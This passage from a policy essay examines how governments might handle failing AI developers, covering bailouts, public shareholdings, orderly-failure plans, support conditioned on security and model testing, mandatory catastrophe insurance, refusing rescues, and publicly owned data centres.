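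France Télécom is a clearer case of a public stake leading towards a rescue, because the French state was protecting its own majority holding when it offered the company a loan in 2002. Suppose a rescue costs 15 and saves a company worth 40. A government with no shares recovers nothing, but one that owns half recovers 20, which is more than the rescue cost. Investors can work this out too, so they have more reason to expect help when the government owns shares.

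*After the AI Crash* proposes that any relief for companies in a crash should give the public something of similar value in return, such as shares. That would be fairer to taxpayers, but it would make the next rescue more tempting unless the government had to sell the shares by a fixed date. The government sold its Chrysler warrants within four years of the law that created the guarantees.

### Plans for an orderly failure

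Since the 2008 crisis, US law has required the largest banks to write plans for their own bankruptcy, often called living wills. A good plan reduces the damage from a failure, which makes a government's refusal to help believable and weakens the expectation of rescue. In the earlier example of ten companies, each failure did 15 of damage and a rescue cost 110, so the government would step in if all ten failed. If failure plans cut the damage to 10 each, ten failures would do 100 of damage, less than the cost of a rescue. The government would let the companies fail, so they would have no reason to gamble together.

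Lenders began charging the largest US banks more for their risk after the crisis, but researchers cannot separate the effect of living wills from the effects of other reforms or the collapse of Lehman Brothers.

The Open Markets Institute argues that ordinary bankruptcy is enough for technology companies because they do not hold the money people need to pay their bills. General Motors and Chrysler went through bankruptcy within weeks in 2009, but the government had arranged the terms in advance and lent them money to keep operating, as part of an $80 billion rescue. An AI developer would also need cash. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations for the next year average about $5.9 billion a month, so operating normally in bankruptcy would be expensive even for a short period.

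A sensible plan would therefore provide for a much smaller service. It could name a company to take over and set aside money to keep models running for hospitals and other critical customers. It should also protect the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or sale to a dangerous buyer, and pay the security staff who guard them. A sudden stop could do serious harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airports, courts and health services.

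The Open Markets Institute and *After the AI Crash* both propose going further by separating the ownership of AI models from the ownership of data centres or cloud services. A cloud company would then be less likely to fail because its own AI business had failed. It could still lose a large customer if an AI developer failed, and many developers already rent their computers from other companies.

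### Tying support to security and testing

Financial terms encourage owners to avoid losing money, which may do little for people outside the company. A government can instead make its help conditional on safety work. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposed this in early 2025. Under its *Special Compute Zones*, the government would help finance new power plants and speed up permits in areas set aside for very large AI data centres, each using at least 5 gigawatts. In return, the companies that build, run and use the sites would have to protect their hardware, networks, staff and supply chains well enough to stop the most sophisticated attackers from stealing AI models.

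IFP argues that a developer that spends enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service may fall behind rivals that don't. In the last section's example, a company valued a precaution at 4 but skipped it because it cost 2 and would lose the company customers worth 3. Support worth more than 1, offered only to companies that took the precaution, would change that decision. With this condition, support that led to more building would not also lead to less caution. If all its rivals had to take the precaution too, the company would lose no customers and would not need the support.

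IFP estimates that electricity makes up only about 5% of the cost of owning and running an AI data centre, so a loan that made power 10% cheaper would save a developer about 0.5% of that cost. Land and permits that let a site open a year earlier could be worth far more, so a developer would accept stricter conditions to get them.

The US government attaches security terms to some of its money. Companies that received grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, had to show how they would protect sensitive research, and the Commerce Department could take money back if they broke the conditions. An earlier programme required recipients of power grid grants to adopt cybersecurity plans. These precedents show that officials can write such terms, but they don't show whether the terms made companies harder to attack. IFP acknowledges that existing security standards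 are not enough for AI data centres and wants government teams to test the sites by trying to break in.

Those tests would cover the theft of a model, but not the harm a model might do while its developer controls it. To address that, the government would need a separate condition, such as requiring the developer to give outside testers several weeks with each new model before its release.

A government may waive its conditions for a company it needs. Officials who consider a half-built data centre vital to national security will hesitate to stop work on it when the owner fails an inspection. The Energy Department lent more to the Vogtle nuclear plant after its contractor went bankrupt, and the telecoms regulator suspended payments that mobile phone companies owed but could not make. A lender can reduce this problem by paying in stages, each after a successful test, because withholding the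 next payment is easier than recovering the last one. Publishing the test results would also make a waiver harder to hide.

The other objection is that many recipients have no control over AI models. AEP Texas can control whether a transmission line is built on time and within budget, but not how long OpenAI tests a model. A utility could put safety terms in its contract with a data centre, which could pass them on to its tenants. But cutting off the power because one tenant skipped a test would punish all the others in the building. IFP avoids part of this problem by placing conditions on a site's users as well as its builders. A lease on federal land would be easier to enforce than a loan to a utility, because the government would deal directly with the company running the data centre.

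Developers can also go elsewhere. IFP notes that Gulf states offer them cheap energy and large amounts of capital. The new permitting law has probably weakened the government's position too, because it speeds up projects without requiring any security in return. CFG, a think tank, has proposed an EU law that would harmonise and speed up the rules on data centres, energy and security inside special zones. Its effect on safety would depend on how strict the common security rules were.

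### Compulsory insurance for catastrophes

Trout proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk in advance through mandatory insurance. The requirement would apply only to the few companies that build the most advanced models, and only to specified disasters, such as an attack on critical infrastructure or the release of a biological weapon. These companies would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high credit rating. They could not use a subsidiary that insures only its parent, since such a subsidiary would have little reason to question the parent's decisions.

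He contrasts this with a broad mandate for perhaps $100 million of cover across many businesses and everyday harms. Insurers would compete for that market and mostly learn what to charge from claims as they came in. They would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it.

The deep mandate has the opposite problem, because insurers might refuse to sell the cover. After talking with them, Trout thinks a few would offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that the market would probably fail well beyond $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which the leading developers could afford.

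He prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, like the one nuclear plant operators formed. If developers failed to set one up, the government would force existing insurers to provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price. Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so they have reason to check one another's work and to fund safety research that helps them all. They also know the technology better than an ordinary insurer.

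A mutual still creates some moral hazard. If one of five equal members caused a $2 billion loss and all five shared it, the careless company would pay only $400 million. A rich developer without insurance would pay the whole amount. Joining a mutual would make that developer more careful only if inspections, or higher premiums for careless members, outweighed the effect of sharing losses. A mutual is more useful when a developer could not pay for a disaster or underestimates the chance of one, because the developer pays premiums every year, even when nothing has gone wrong.

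The best evidence that compulsory cover can make companies more careful comes from the Texas rule for oil drillers, which reduced both abandoned wells and violations. But insurers in Texas could learn from thousands of wells and many past failures, and no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. Trout discusses an objection by the scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that insurers have struggled to price the cyber risks of individual companies and would find AI harder still. He replies that an insurer can refuse cover to a company that lacks certain safeguards, as some cyber insurers do with customers that rely on passwords alone. Even a crude premium based on a developer's size would discourage the developer from expanding too fast, though it would not reward better testing.

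Rapid change makes pricing harder. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase during a one-year policy. The report therefore recommends testing systems directly instead of relying on past claims. It also finds that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a single flaw could lead to claims from many customers at once. A mutual with few members could do little to spread such a loss.

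Both works consider government backstops for losses too large for private insurers. Trout warns that a badly designed backstop would create severe moral hazard, so the government would again face the problem of charging a fee that reflects the risk.

### Refusing to rescue anyone

The Open Markets Institute would let failing AI companies go bankrupt and spend public money on workers, retirees and electricity customers instead. The AI Now Institute wants the government to make clear that it will not tolerate a bailout, and West urged Congress to stop one. These proposals are meant to reduce the expectation of a rescue, but they would not change a loan or guarantee that the government had already signed.

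A government can refuse to bail out a company. In 1970 Congress declined to save the railway company Penn Central, even though President Nixon and the Federal Reserve supported a bailout, and the company went bankrupt. Congress then preserved useful parts of the network, partly by creating the passenger railway Amtrak. But in August 1971 it guaranteed $250 million of loans to Lockheed, a defence contractor it considered essential to national security.

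AI developers could make the same case as Lockheed. The Open Markets Institute disputes that chatbots and similar systems are strategically important, partly because they make too many mistakes for military use. But in April 2026 Anthropic unveiled a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Officials may not want the developer of such a model to fail, or its models to go to an unknown buyer.

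Protecting jobs is a weaker argument for a bailout than it was for car makers. Nvidia and Alphabet together employ about 230,000 people, fewer than General Motors did in 2008. The threat to people's savings would put more pressure on a government to step in. *After the AI Crash* cites an estimate that a fall like the dot-com crash could destroy more than $20 trillion of household wealth, and the AI Now Institute's *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse* warns of losses to pensions and life insurance. Opponents of a bailout cite these dangers as reasons to act early, but the same dangers make it harder to believe that a government would refuse one.

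Aid for households, like a failure plan, makes a refusal to rescue more credible by reducing the harm that a bankruptcy does to other people. Another part of the Open Markets Institute's plan could make a refusal less credible. To protect competition, it would stop the technology giants from buying failed developers and cloud companies cheaply. Without the richest buyers, the assets would sell for less and lenders would lose more, which would strengthen the case for a rescue.

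### Publicly owned computing

A government could also own data centres. Sam Altman suggested that governments build AI infrastructure and keep the profits. *After the AI Crash* proposes waiting for a crash, then turning abandoned data centres into a public cloud and continuing to fund research in the public interest. Either plan could keep more building from leading to less caution, because the government could require every tenant to test its models and could give computing time to safety researchers.

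The second plan could also be a bailout, depending on the price the government pays. In the first section's example, a data centre cost $1 billion, of which $800 million was borrowed, and sold for $500 million after demand fell short. If the government bought it for $500 million, the owners and lenders would bear the same losses as if anyone else had bought it at that price. A price of $800 million would repay the lenders in full, and $1 billion would cover the owners' investment too. Even a promise to buy at the market price could make lenders less cautious, since they would know a large buyer was waiting. The government would also have to keep spending after the purchase, because the data centre's chips may be nearly obsolete by then.

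The Great Plains gas plant covered its running costs under the Energy Department, which is some evidence that a government can run a failed project. Building new data centres, which Altman suggested governments could do, is riskier for taxpayers than buying failed ones cheaply. Public owners can also be careless, as Germany's state-owned Landesbanken were after 2001.
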